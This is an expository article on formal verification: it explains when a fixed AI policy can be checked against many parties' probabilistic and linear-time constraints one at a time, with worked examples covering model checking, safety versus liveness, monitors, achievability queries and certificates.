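# When checking a fixed AI policy against many formal constraints splits into separate checks

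## Policies, runs and constraints

A formal constraint on an AI system is a requirement stated mathematically, precisely enough for a computer to check whether the system meets it. "The probability that a request goes unanswered is at most 0.05" is a formal constraint, given a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings in which that probability has a definite value. "Treat every customer fairly" is too vague to be one. Probabilistic model checking is the branch of computer science that checks such constraints for systems with random behaviour.

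An AI system that acts for many people can be subject to many such constraints, written by different people. For example, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each system would have a world model (a mathematical model of how the environment responds to the system's actions), a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification inside the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. They allow several specifications at once, and would like collective deliberation to set the acceptable levels of risk. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines. In the programme's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over the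 specifications. An earlier ARIA call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asked for ways to handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances. Each person or group that contributes constraints is a party.

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge that such verification methods are not yet common or practical for frontier AI systems. The mathematics is much older than the proposal, though, and applies to any system for which someone can write down a model.

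### The world model and the policy

The usual world model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a finite set of actions, some of which are available in each state. For every state s and available action a, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. Labels on the states record the facts that constraints are about, such as "a request from A is waiting". The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects the future.

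*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, uses a children's board game as its running example. The players cooperate to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die each show a fruit to pick, one moves the raven a step closer, and one shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit. A state records how much fruit hangs on each tree, how far away the raven is and what the die shows, so there are about 22,500 states. In almost all of them there is nothing to decide, because the player has a choice only when the die shows the basket.

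A policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action from what has happened so far. In the game, "when the basket comes up, pick from the fullest tree" is a policy. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives the general definition, under the name "strategy", as a function from finite histories to probability distributions over the available actions. A policy's choices may therefore depend on past events and may be random. The choices of a memoryless policy depend only on the current state.

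Fix the policy inside the world model and no choices remain. What is left is a purely random process, the induced Markov chain. If the policy π is memoryless, the chain has the same states as the Markov decision process and moves from s to s′ with probability

Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

that is, the chance that the policy picks a, times the chance that a leads to s′, summed over the actions. If the policy has memory, Etessami and colleagues take whole histories as the states of the chain. From a history h that ends in state v, the chain moves to "h, then a, then v′" with probability π(a | h) · P(v, a, v′). There are infinitely many histories, which sounds worse than it is. When the policy's memory can take only finitely many values, pairs of a model state and a memory value do the same job, and the chain is finite again.

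A run is an infinite sequence of states that represents one complete history of the system and its environment. A process that stops counts as repeating its last state forever. In the induced chain, the probability of any finite beginning of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These products determine the probability of every set of runs used below.

The induced chain can also be used to check properties unrelated to how the policy was produced. Volk and colleagues built the chain for the policy that wins the orchard game most often, with probability 0.63. They found that under this policy the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77. A policy designed only for that goal would reach 0.91, but searching for a better policy is a different task from checking a given one.

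### Constraints on runs and on probabilities

A linear-time constraint is a set of allowed runs. The policy satisfies it when every possible run is allowed, where "possible" means that each step has a probability above zero. Writing Runs(π) for the possible runs under the policy π and C for the allowed ones, the condition is

Runs(π) ⊆ C.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) used this definition for ordinary programs in *Defining Liveness*, and two of their examples suit a system that schedules other people's requests.

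The first is first-come-first-served, which requires the system to handle requests in the order they arrive. This is a safety constraint because any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment, when the system handles a later request ahead of an earlier one, and nothing afterwards can undo that. In general, C is a safety constraint if every run outside C has a finite beginning whose continuations are all outside C.

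The second is guaranteed service, meaning that the system eventually satisfies every request. A violation never becomes certain at any particular step, because however long a request has waited, the next step might satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider call C a liveness constraint if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in C. Guaranteed service is a liveness constraint, so no finite observation can refute it, and no finite observation can confirm it either. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026), a theory of what finite observations can settle with proofs checked by computer, gives a short argument for this. After any finite beginning, the run violates the constraint if only requests follow and satisfies it if only acknowledgements follow.

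Adding a deadline to a liveness constraint makes it a safety constraint. Lamport observes in *Liveness* that "this happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property, because a finite part of the run is enough to show that it has failed. A party's requirement that it get an answer within the hour is therefore a safety constraint too.

Many constraints combine safety and liveness. "Handle only urgent requests until the backlog is gone" forbids non-urgent requests while the backlog lasts and also requires that the backlog eventually be gone. Alpern and Schneider proved that every linear-time constraint P is the intersection of a safety constraint and a liveness constraint. Let S be the smallest safety constraint that contains P, and let L contain all runs except those in S but outside P. The intersection of S and L is then exactly P. L is a liveness constraint because every finite beginning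 has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is in P, then none is in S either, since S would otherwise not be the smallest, so every continuation is in L.

"Safety" in this technical sense has little to do with harm. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their "safety specification" uses the word in the broader sense common in AI, and such a specification may well contain liveness constraints.

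Few real systems can guarantee anything about every possible run, so constraints are often numerical. A threshold constraint requires one probability or expected value to be above or below a stated number. "The probability that the system answers A's request is at least 0.90" is a threshold constraint on a probability. For an expected value, the model assigns a reward or cost to actions, and the constraint applies to the average total. In the orchard game, a reward of 1 for each roll of the die makes the expected total equal to the average length of the game, which is between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds depending on the policy. Some policies therefore meet the constraint "The game lasts at most 22 rounds on average" and others do not.

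A linear-time constraint is equivalent to a threshold constraint with the threshold at 1 when it is a safety constraint, but the two can differ for liveness constraints. A run that breaks a safety constraint does so after finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so a possible violation always has a probability above zero. For a liveness constraint, a possible violation can have probability zero. For example, someone who tosses a coin forever will get heads at some point with probability 1, yet the run that shows tails every time is possible, because each of its steps has probability one half. So "eventually heads" fails as a linear-time constraint but passes as a threshold constraint with the threshold at 1, and a party has to choose which of the two it means.

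Checking one constraint gives a verdict of pass, fail or unknown. The verdict is unknown if the check runs out of time or memory, or if its margin of error is too wide. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision setting from 0.000001 to 0.1, it calculated the chance of winning the orchard game as 0.58 instead of the accurate 0.63. If the constraint had required a chance of at least 0.60, the only justified verdict at that precision would have been "unknown".

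### Monitors and products

The basic calculation is the probability that the chain ever reaches a given set of target states, which is found by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. The probability is 1 at target states, 0 at states that cannot reach the target, and at all other states the average of the next states' values, weighted by their probabilities. Most constraints, however, are about the order of events, and the model's current state may not show what happened earlier.

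One example is a chain with three states. In "arrival" the system has received a request. In "check" it checks that the sender has permission. In "execute" it carries out the request, and the chain stays there. The system goes from "arrival" to "check" with probability 0.95 and straight to "execute" with probability 0.05. It goes from "check" to "execute" with probability 0.80 and back to "arrival" with probability 0.20, which happens when the sender has to add some detail. The constraint is that the system never executes a request before it has checked permission at least once. A run in "execute" may have satisfied or violated the constraint, and the state is the same in both cases.

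A monitor supplies the missing memory. It is a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states of its own) that reads a run step by step and records whether a constraint is being kept. For this constraint it needs three states: "unchecked", "checked" and "broken". It starts in "unchecked" and switches to "checked" if the chain enters "check" first, or to "broken" if the chain enters "execute" first. Once in "broken", it stays there.

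The product combines the two machines. Its states are pairs of a model state and a monitor state, the model half moves as before, and the monitor half follows along. Nine pairs are conceivable here and only five can occur:

| Product state | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| (arrival, unchecked) | (check, checked) 0.95; (execute, broken) 0.05 |
| (check, checked) | (execute, checked) 0.80; (arrival, checked) 0.20 |
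| (arrival, checked) | (check, checked) 0.95; (execute, checked) 0.05 |
| (execute, checked) | stays there |
| (execute, broken) | stays there |

The probability that the system breaks the constraint is now the probability of reaching (execute, broken), which is 0.05 in the table. Counting jumps from "arrival" to "execute" in the original chain would wrongly give about 0.062, because it would include jumps made after the system had already checked and been sent back.

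The product keeps the transition probabilities of the chain (Fischer, 2025, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*). Because the monitor is deterministic, it adds no randomness, and every run of the chain corresponds to exactly one run of the product. Fischer's automaton reads the state that the chain is leaving, while the one in *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) reads the state that the chain is entering, as in the table. This shifts the automaton's updates by one step but changes no probability. The construction also works for any safety constraint for which a finite automaton can recognise the beginnings of runs that no continuation can repair. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) uses it in that general form, and for models that still contain choices.

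Monitors for liveness constraints have no "broken" state. The monitor for "every request eventually gets an answer" has two states, "clear" and "owing", and a run is allowed if it visits "clear" infinitely often. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain ends up in a group of states that it can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Fischer therefore sorts these groups in the product into good and bad. Here, a group is good if it contains a "clear" state. The probability that the constraint holds is the probability of ending up in a good group, so checking the constraint again means computing the probability of reaching certain states.

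This is consistent with the earlier argument that finite observation settles nothing about guaranteed service. A monitor attached to a live system can use only the run so far, which is often useless. Fischer cites a count in which 43 of 97 constraints, drawn from a collection of common software specifications, leave such a monitor undecided forever. A check on the product uses the whole chain, including every possible continuation of the run.

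### A scheduler with two parties

Etessami and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a server and two clients. Each client wants every request to get a response eventually. A simpler version with invented numbers raises the main question about lists of constraints.

An AI scheduler has one request from party A, one from party B, and limited time on a machine. It can send both in a single batch, which crashes with probability 0.10, and then neither request gets through. Or it can send them one after the other. The first then always gets through, but the second gets through with probability 0.80 because the time may run out.

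Policy 1 always sends the batch. Policy 2 tosses a fair coin to decide whose request goes first, then sends the requests one at a time. Under policy 2, the scheduler serves only A if A wins the toss and B's request then times out, which has probability 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. It serves only B with the same probability, and it serves both with probability 0.80.

| The scheduler serves | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
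|---|---|---|
| both A and B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| only A | 0 | 0.10 |
| only B | 0 | 0.10 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0 |

Each party contributes one threshold constraint, which requires the scheduler to serve its request with probability at least 0.90. Under policy 1, the scheduler serves A and B with probability 0.90 each. Under policy 2, it serves each with probability 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. Both policies therefore satisfy both constraints.

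One analyst could have checked A's constraint and another B's without sharing results. Checks are separate when each covers one constraint and has no access to the results of the others. Separate checks are convenient, and with hundreds of parties they may be the only practical arrangement. The question is when the separate verdicts on a fixed policy are enough to determine whether it satisfies all the constraints.

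## Why a list of constraints can be checked one at a time

For linear-time constraints, separate verdicts on a fixed policy are always enough. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the sets of allowed runs that the parties contribute. A run respects the whole list if it lies in all of these sets, which is to say in their intersection. The policy π therefore satisfies the whole list when

Runs(π) ⊆ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

If Runs(π) is contained in the intersection of the constraint sets, then Runs(π) ⊆ Cᵢ for every i, so every separate check passes. Conversely, if every separate check passes, then every possible run lies in each Cᵢ and therefore in their intersection.

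The proof makes no assumptions about the constraints. They may overlap or concern the same request, there may be infinitely many of them, and they may contradict each other. For example, if A requires the system to handle A's request first and B requires it to handle B's first, no run can satisfy both. A policy always has at least one possible run, so at least one of the two checks will fail, even if nobody noticed the contradiction beforehand.

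Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) defines satisfaction through the same kind of inclusion, but with traces, which are the sequences of labels along the runs, instead of runs. The same proof works for traces.

A list fails as soon as one of its checks fails, even if the others are still running. It passes only when every check has passed. If no check has failed but some have come back "unknown", the list's verdict is also "unknown".

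The equivalence also lets an analyst split a single constraint. Alpern and Schneider's theorem turns every linear-time constraint into one safety constraint and one liveness constraint, so two checks can always replace one. Baier and Katoen give the example of a group of computers that must elect one of its members as leader. They require that there is never more than one leader at a time (safety) and that there is a leader infinitely often (liveness). Requiring exactly one leader at all times would be too strict for a realistic system, because handing over the role takes time. Requiring only that there is exactly one leader infinitely often would be too weak, because it would allow several leaders at other times.

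A failed check shows only that some possible run breaks the constraint, so a constraint and its opposite can both fail. In another of Baier and Katoen's examples, a system moves from its starting state either to a state with the label a or to one without it, and then stays there. "The run eventually reaches a" fails because some runs go to the unlabelled state, and "the run never reaches a" fails because the other runs go to the labelled one.

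### Joint checks and checks that make assumptions

Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)*, mention computer chip designs with hundreds or even thousands of constraints, and prove the equivalence above for safety constraints. They compare separate checks with one joint check of the whole list. If the joint check passes, it proves every constraint. If it fails, it produces one run that breaks at least one constraint. The constraints that this run doesn't break could still fail on other runs, so the engineer has to remove the broken ones and check the rest again. There may also be no single run that breaks all the faulty constraints.

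Their own method weakens each check. The check on constraint i follows each run only until some constraint on the list breaks, and it passes if constraint i is never among the first to break. If all the checks pass, every constraint holds throughout every run. If a constraint broke on some run, there would be a first moment at which one did, and the check on that constraint would have failed.

Passing one weakened check on its own proves much less. Goldberg and colleagues use the example of a counter that should return to zero when it reaches 128 but, because of a bug, does so only if someone is requesting a reset at that moment. The first constraint is that a reset request is always present, which fails immediately because requests come from outside. The second is that the counter never exceeds 128. This is also false, but its weakened check passes because the counter exceeds 128 only on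 runs where the first constraint has already failed.

The method also relies on there being a first moment of failure, which liveness constraints do not have. Suppose the constraints are "the system eventually serves A" and "the system eventually serves B". On a run where it never serves anyone, "if it eventually serves B, it eventually serves A" is true, and so is the converse. If each check assumes the other's constraint, both could pass even though both constraints are false.

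A check that uses the result of an earlier one is no longer separate, but it can take less computation and gives the same verdict. If an earlier check has shown that every possible run lies in some set K, an analyst can add runs outside K to the next constraint, or remove them, without affecting whether it passes, because those runs never occur. *Simplifying LTL Model Checking Given Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses this freedom to find automata that speed up checks of constraints written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for linear-time constraints. According to the paper, choosing the smallest set of runs can slow the check, because a small set may need a large automaton.

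### Thresholds and probability one

With threshold constraints there is hardly anything to prove. Once the policy is fixed, each threshold constraint compares one number of the induced Markov chain with a stated bound. Writing x₁, …, xₙ for these numbers and c₁, …, cₙ for the bounds, the list has the form

x₁ ≥ c₁ and x₂ ≥ c₂ and … and xₙ ≥ cₙ,

with ≤ in place of ≥ where a constraint sets an upper limit. Such a statement is true exactly when each of its parts is true. Some of the numbers can be probabilities and others expected values, and linear-time constraints can stand in the same list.

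Two analysts can check different constraints independently, even if they use different monitors and so work on different products, because each product keeps the transition probabilities of the original chain. Suppose one party requires a probability of at least 0.60 of winning the orchard game, and another requires a probability of at least 0.75 of picking all the cherries. For the policy that wins most often, one analyst can find that the first probability is 0.63 and the other that the second is 0.77, so the policy satisfies both parties.

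Nothing in such a list restricts how often the two outcomes occur on the same run. In general, the separate probabilities do not determine the joint probability, but they do when they are equal to one. To see why, let E be a set of runs with probability 1, and let D be any other set of runs that has a probability. D consists of a part inside E and a part outside E. The runs outside E have total probability 1 − 1 = 0, so the outside part contributes nothing, and

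Pr(D) = Pr(D and E).

If D has probability 1 too, then so does "D and E". Adding one constraint at a time extends this to any finite list.

For an infinite list E₁, E₂, E₃, …, let Fₙ be the set of runs that satisfy the first n constraints. Every Fₙ has probability 1 by the finite case, and each Fₙ contains the next one. The probability of satisfying the whole list is therefore the limit of the probabilities of the Fₙ, which is 1.

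Infinite lists come up naturally in systems that never stop. Baier and Katoen describe a communication protocol that sends a message over a channel which loses it with probability 1/10. After a loss the sender tries again. The message arrives within three tries with probability 0.999, and it arrives eventually with probability

9/10 × (1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …) = 1.

If the sender moves on to a new message after each delivery, forever, each message eventually arrives with probability 1, so with probability 1 all of the infinitely many messages arrive. The same reasoning fails when the probability is 0.999. If each message has a 0.999 probability of arriving within three tries and the losses are independent, the probability that all of the first thousand messages do so is only about 0.37.

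The formula Pr(D) = Pr(D and E) also applies when only one of the constraints has probability one. If the system serves A with probability 1 and B with probability 0.90, then it serves both with probability exactly 0.90. An analyst calculating a joint probability can therefore ignore every constraint that the system satisfies with probability 1.

The infinite version requires that the constraints can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, any particular infinite sequence s has probability 0, so the constraint "the result is not s" holds with probability 1. But these constraints cannot all hold together, because the tosses produce some sequence. There is one constraint for each infinite sequence, and there are too many infinite sequences to number. This requirement hardly matters in practice, because constraints written as finite texts can always be numbered.

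### "Or" and "some run"

The proof for linear-time constraints worked because the policy must satisfy "every run satisfies X and Y". If "and" becomes "or", or "every" becomes "some", the proof fails. Two policies show both failures. Each tosses a fair coin once, so it has two possible runs. Under the either-or policy, the system serves only A after heads and only B after tails. Under the all-or-nothing policy, it serves both after heads and neither after tails.

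| | Either-or policy | All-or-nothing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Every run serves A | no | no |
| Every run serves B | no | no |
| Some run serves A | yes | yes |
| Some run serves B | yes | yes |
| Probability of serving A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of serving B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every run serves A or B | yes | no |
| Some run serves both A and B | no | yes |

The policies agree on everything about A alone and everything about B alone, and disagree on the last two rows.

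Separate checks can still help with "every run satisfies A or B". If every run satisfies A, then every run satisfies A or B, so one pass is enough. If both checks fail, the combined constraint may still hold, because the runs that fail A may all satisfy B. In an example from Baier and Katoen, two programs take turns using a shared resource. In every run of their model, at least one program uses the resource infinitely often, but neither is certain to, because the other could go first every time.

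Separate checks can refute the constraint "some run serves both A and B", but they can't confirm it. If no run serves A, then no run serves both. If some run serves A and some run serves B, they may be different runs. Baier and Katoen mention a similar requirement that, whatever has happened so far, it is still possible to reach a state where an error has been repaired. A party may likewise want proof that a system's other rules still allow it to serve two clients on the same day.

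The two failures are closely related because "every run satisfies X or Y" is false exactly when some run breaks both X and Y, which is a "some run" claim with an "and". By the same reasoning, "some run satisfies X or Y" splits, just as "every run satisfies X and Y" does.

"X or Y" and "some run serves both A and B" can still be checked, but not by combining separate verdicts. The runs that satisfy X or Y form a set of allowed runs, so "X or Y" is a single linear-time constraint, and a product with both parties' monitors can decide it. "Some run serves both A and B" also has a shortcut. The policy has such a run if it can reach a state where it serves A and from there reach a state where it serves B, or the same with A and B swapped. Baier and Katoen give this rule, but their printed formula joins the two halves with "and" instead of "or". The "or" is needed because a system that serves A,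 then B, and then stops has a run that serves both, but it cannot serve them in the opposite order. The two searches are not separate checks, since the search for B starts from the states that the search for A found.

### Rewriting a constraint before checking it

Parties often state several requirements in one sentence, and the words around the "and" determine whether an analyst can split it into separate requirements. In the table below, a, b, c, p, q and r are facts about the current state.

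| Constraint on every run | Splits? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always (a and b) | yes | both must hold at every moment, which is also what "always a" and "always b" require together |
| Eventually (a and b) | no | a and b may come at different moments |
| From some point on, always (a and b) | yes | after the later of the two starting points, both hold |
| Infinitely often (a and b) | no | a and b may alternate forever |
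| (a and b) until c | yes | both hold up to the first c |
| a until (b and c) | no | b and c may come at different moments |
| Always (if p, then q and r) | yes | "always (if p, then q)" and "always (if p, then r)" |
| Always (if p or q, then r) | yes | "always (if p, then r)" and "always (if q, then r)" |
| Always (a or b) | no | a may hold at some moments and b at others |

Baier and Katoen's counterexample for "eventually" is a system that switches between a state where only a holds and a state where only b holds. Every run eventually satisfies a and eventually satisfies b, but never both at once. Similarly, a scheduler can give A and B a turn each without ever bringing them into the same call.

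*Runtime Verification on Abstract Finite State Models* (Jevitha, Jayaraman and Sethumadhavan, 2024) uses the rule for "always" to make checks smaller. Its example is a shared resource that several programs may read at once but only one may write to, and only when nobody is reading. The constraint requires three things at every moment: no writer is active while there are active readers, the number of readers is not negative, and the number of writers is 0 or 1. To check all three together, the model has to distinguish three cases for the number of readers: negative, zero and positive. When they are checked separately, two cases are enough for each, but the analyst has to build three models instead of one.

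They also list rules for constraints on the order of events, such as "every path from a request to the use of a resource passes through an authorisation". An "or" at the start of the path, as in "a request from A or from B", splits the constraint into one for A's requests and one for B's. An "or" at the end also splits it. An "or" in the middle, as in "passes through an authorisation by the owner or by an administrator", does not, because some paths may go through the owner and others through an administrator.

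A single run eventually reaches a or b exactly when it eventually reaches a or eventually reaches b, and Baier and Katoen list this as a valid law. The law applies to one run at a time, so it doesn't let us split "eventually (a or b)" when the constraint covers every run. Under the either-or policy, every run eventually reaches a or b, but some runs never reach a and others never reach b.

### Three meanings of "and"

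The requirement "The system must serve A and B with probability at least 0.90" could mean two threshold constraints, Pr(A) ≥ 0.90 and Pr(B) ≥ 0.90, where A and B stand for the runs that serve each party. The "and" then joins two constraints, which can be checked separately. The requirement could also mean a single constraint, Pr(A and B) ≥ 0.90, with the "and" inside one probability. This is stricter, because the system cannot serve both parties more often than it serves either one. For instance, Policy 2 of the scheduler meets the two separate constraints but not the single one.

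The weaker requirement "the system must be able to serve A and B" puts the "and" under "there exists". It is met if at least one possible run serves both, however unlikely that run is.

The first two readings are easy to confuse because they are often equivalent. "Every run serves A, and every run serves B" means the same as "every run serves A and B", and the readings also agree when the required probability is one. They differ when a threshold is below one, as it is in most real requirements.

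### The same-results test

The coin-tossing policies illustrate a general test for whether separate checks can ever be enough. Suppose that two policies give the same result on every separate check, but only one satisfies some further constraint. No procedure that takes only those results as input can decide the further constraint, because it gives the same answer for both policies, and that answer is wrong for one of them. More computing power does not help. Randomness does not help either, because a randomized procedure that always answers "pass" or "fail" is still wrong at least half the time for at least one of the policies.

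If no two policies have the same separate results but differ on whether they satisfy the constraint, the separate results determine whether it holds, and the only remaining task is to find the rule for combining them. We can also apply this test to one combination of results at a time. For example, "every run serves A or B" holds if the check for A or the check for B passes, so the question stays open only when both fail.

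The test works for infinitely many checks too. Baier and Katoen compare two vending machines that sell soda and beer. One takes a coin and chooses the drink at the last moment. The other blocks one of its two buttons as soon as it has taken the coin. Someone who can observe only payments and drinks would see the same possible sequences from both machines, with each payment followed by a soda or a beer. Every linear-time constraint on payments and drinks therefore gets the same verdict for both. A customer who wants both drinks to remain possible until one is dispensed should still prefer the first machine, but no list of linear-time checks on payments and drinks, even an infinite one, can show this.

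How much an analyst can decide from separate checks also depends on what each check returns. A check may return only a verdict, such as "pass" for a threshold of 0.90, or it may return the number itself, such as 0.93, which gives the verdict for any other threshold too. If the party later raises its requirement to 0.95, an analyst who has the number already knows that the policy fails, without checking again.

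Some constraints can only be checked using the probabilities themselves, not just pass/fail results. Suppose one policy serves A with probability 0.96 and B with probability 0.92, and another does the reverse. Both policies pass a check that each party is served with probability at least 0.90. If a further constraint requires the system to serve A at least as often as B, only the first policy satisfies it. The pass/fail results are the same for both policies, so we have to compare the two probabilities to check this constraint.

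Policies 1 and 2 of the scheduler agree on how often they serve each party, but Policy 1 serves both parties with probability 0.90 and Policy 2 with probability 0.80. A procedure that receives only the two separate probabilities therefore cannot decide whether the scheduler serves both parties with probability at least 0.85, so the analyst needs a different kind of check.

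## Why the policy has to be fixed first

The results about separate checks so far concern one given policy. Someone who is still designing a system has a different question, which is whether any policy meets the whole list. For threshold constraints this is called an achievability query. Given constraints C₁, …, Cₙ and bounds c₁, …, cₙ, it asks whether there is a single policy under which

Pr(C₁) ≥ c₁ and … and Pr(Cₙ) ≥ cₙ.

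Separate searches, one per constraint, are not enough to answer it.

### Two goals and three actions

Etessami and colleagues show this with a system that chooses once among three actions. Each action leads to one of two goals, or to neither, with known probabilities. Suppose party A cares about one goal and party B about the other.

| Action | Probability of reaching A's goal | Probability of reaching B's goal |
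|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A requires a probability of at least 0.6 and B requires at least 0.8, always taking action 1 satisfies A and always taking action 2 satisfies B, but no policy satisfies both. A policy can choose at random, taking the three actions with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, so it reaches A's goal with probability 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₃. This is as high as 0.6 only when w₁ = 1, and a policy that always takes action 1 never reaches B's goal.

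Random choice makes more pairs of probabilities available. A policy that tosses a fair coin between actions 1 and 3 reaches A's goal with probability 0.55 and B's with probability 0.25, the averages of the two rows. The best available pairs form the Pareto curve, on which no policy can raise one probability without lowering the other. In this example, the curve consists of two straight segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and one from there to (0, 0.8). Along the first segment, raising A's probability by 0.01 lowers B's by 0.05. If A's probability must be at least 0.55, B's can be at most 0.25.

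As with "some run", "there is a policy that satisfies A and B" does not follow from "there is a policy that satisfies A, and there is a policy that satisfies B", because the two policies may be different. If no policy satisfies A, then none satisfies the whole list, so searching separately for each constraint can show that no policy satisfies them all, but it can't show that one does.

Separate searches are enough in the exceptional case where each party only requires its goal to have some probability above zero, as Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) prove in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*. Given a suitable policy for each of the n goals, a combined policy can pick one of them at random at the start. Each goal then keeps at least 1/n of the probability it had under its own policy. The combined policy has to remember which one it picked. In another small model from Etessami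 and colleagues, a policy can satisfy either of two constraints with probability 1, but it needs both memory and randomness to give each a positive probability.

The orchard game, a larger model, also shows that searching and checking can give different results. Suppose one party requires a 0.60 chance of winning and another a 0.90 chance of getting all the cherries. Separate searches would find each requirement achievable, because the best policies for the two goals reach 0.63 and 0.91. But the policy that Volk and colleagues found for winning gets all the cherries with probability only 0.77, so it meets the first requirement and fails the second. Neither the searches nor the check shows whether some third policy meets both.

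### Searching with all the thresholds at once

Etessami and colleagues answer achievability queries with a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve. Take a model in which a run stops when it reaches a target state, and remove the states from which no target is reachable. For every remaining state s that is not a target and every action a, the program has an unknown y(s, a), the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Departures from a state have to match arrivals, so

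Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + Σ P(r, a, s) · y(r, a),

where start(s) is the probability that the run starts in s, and the second sum covers all non-target states r and their actions a. Because a run stops at its first target, the probability of reaching a target t equals the expected number of arrivals there, Σ P(r, a, t) · y(r, a). Each party's threshold then becomes one more linear inequality, which requires the sum of these arrivals over the party's own targets to be at least the party's bound.

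If the program has a solution, it also gives the policy, which takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the total of y over all actions in s. If the program has no solution, no policy of any kind meets the thresholds. Etessami and colleagues prove that memory never helps for goals of this type, although randomness may help.

For the three actions, the program is

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1, 0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃ ≥ c₁, 0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃ ≥ c₂.

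Both thresholds depend on the same unknowns. An analyst working only for A, with a bound of 0.6, would return y₁ = 1, and one working only for B, with a bound of 0.8, would return y₂ = 1. These answers can't be combined, because the unknowns describe one policy. Once the policy is fixed, the y's are known numbers and each inequality can be checked separately.

For constraints on the order of events, the analyst first builds a product of the model with automata for all the constraints and then solves a program of the same kind. For a fixed list of constraints, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. If the parties write the constraints in LTL, the running time can be doubly exponential in their length, but the worst case is already doubly exponential when searching for a policy that meets a single LTL constraint. Computing the whole Pareto curve can take longer. Etessami and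 colleagues construct models with n states and two goals in which the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in n, though an algorithm can approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

According to *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026), the model checkers PRISM and Storm both answer several kinds of achievability query. Volk and colleagues use Storm for a variant that optimises one quantity under a threshold on another. They compute the longest the orchard game can last on average if the players must still win with probability at least 0.60, which is shorter than the 22.3 rounds possible without the threshold.

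### Certificates for the answer

Model checkers are complicated programs and sometimes have bugs. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore compute a certificate along with each answer. A certificate is a set of numbers with which anyone can confirm the answer without trusting the software that produced it. For a "yes", the main part is a solution y of the linear program, which the reader can check by putting the numbers into the inequalities.

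A "no" can be confirmed with a certificate that contains a weight for each constraint, even though it is a statement about infinitely many policies. In the three-action example, each weight can be 1, so we add the two probabilities. They add up to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 under actions 1, 2 and 3. A policy that mixes the actions gets an average of these sums, which can't exceed 1.0. The thresholds 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.4, so no policy can meet both.

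Adding the two probabilities is not always enough to show that no policy meets both thresholds. The thresholds 0.55 and 0.30 add up to only 0.85, but no policy meets both, because B can have at most 0.25 when A has 0.55. Giving A's probability a weight of 5 shows this. The weighted sums for the three actions are 3.0, 0.8 and 3.0, so no policy can exceed 3.0, while the thresholds require 5 × 0.55 + 0.30 = 3.05. Suitable weights exist whenever no policy meets the thresholds, because mixing policies makes the set of achievable pairs convex, and a straight line can always separate a convex set from a point outside it.

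The certificates become long when constraints concern what happens forever. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a system can stay indefinitely in a pair of states. One constraint requires it to visit the first state infinitely often, and the other requires it to eventually stop visiting that state. While it stays in the pair, it can satisfy either constraint with probability 1, but never both on the same run. A certificate has to record which combinations of constraints are compatible in each such part of the model, and each added constraint doubles the number of combinations. Certificate size therefore grows linearly with the model but exponentially with the number of constraints.

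Baier and colleagues tested their tool on 165 combinations of models and queries. In many cases producing the certificate at most doubled the running time, but in a few it took much longer.

### When the environment still has choices

Fixing the system's policy does not always leave a purely random process. Users, other companies' software or an opponent may make choices for which nobody can state probabilities. The probabilities of random events may also be uncertain. For instance, Volk and colleagues let each face of the die in the orchard game have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36. The players' best chance of winning is then 0.43 if the probabilities are always the least favourable to them and 0.80 if they are always the most favourable.

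Fixing the policy leaves a Markov decision process in which the environment chooses the actions. An environment behaviour is a rule for making these choices and, like a policy, may use memory and randomness. A party that wants a guarantee will require its constraint to hold under every environment behaviour.

"For every behaviour" splits over "and" just as "for every run" does. Every behaviour meets both A's and B's thresholds exactly when every behaviour meets A's and every behaviour meets B's. One analyst can therefore calculate the lowest probability that any behaviour gives A and compare it with A's bound, another can do the same for B, and the list passes if both checks pass.

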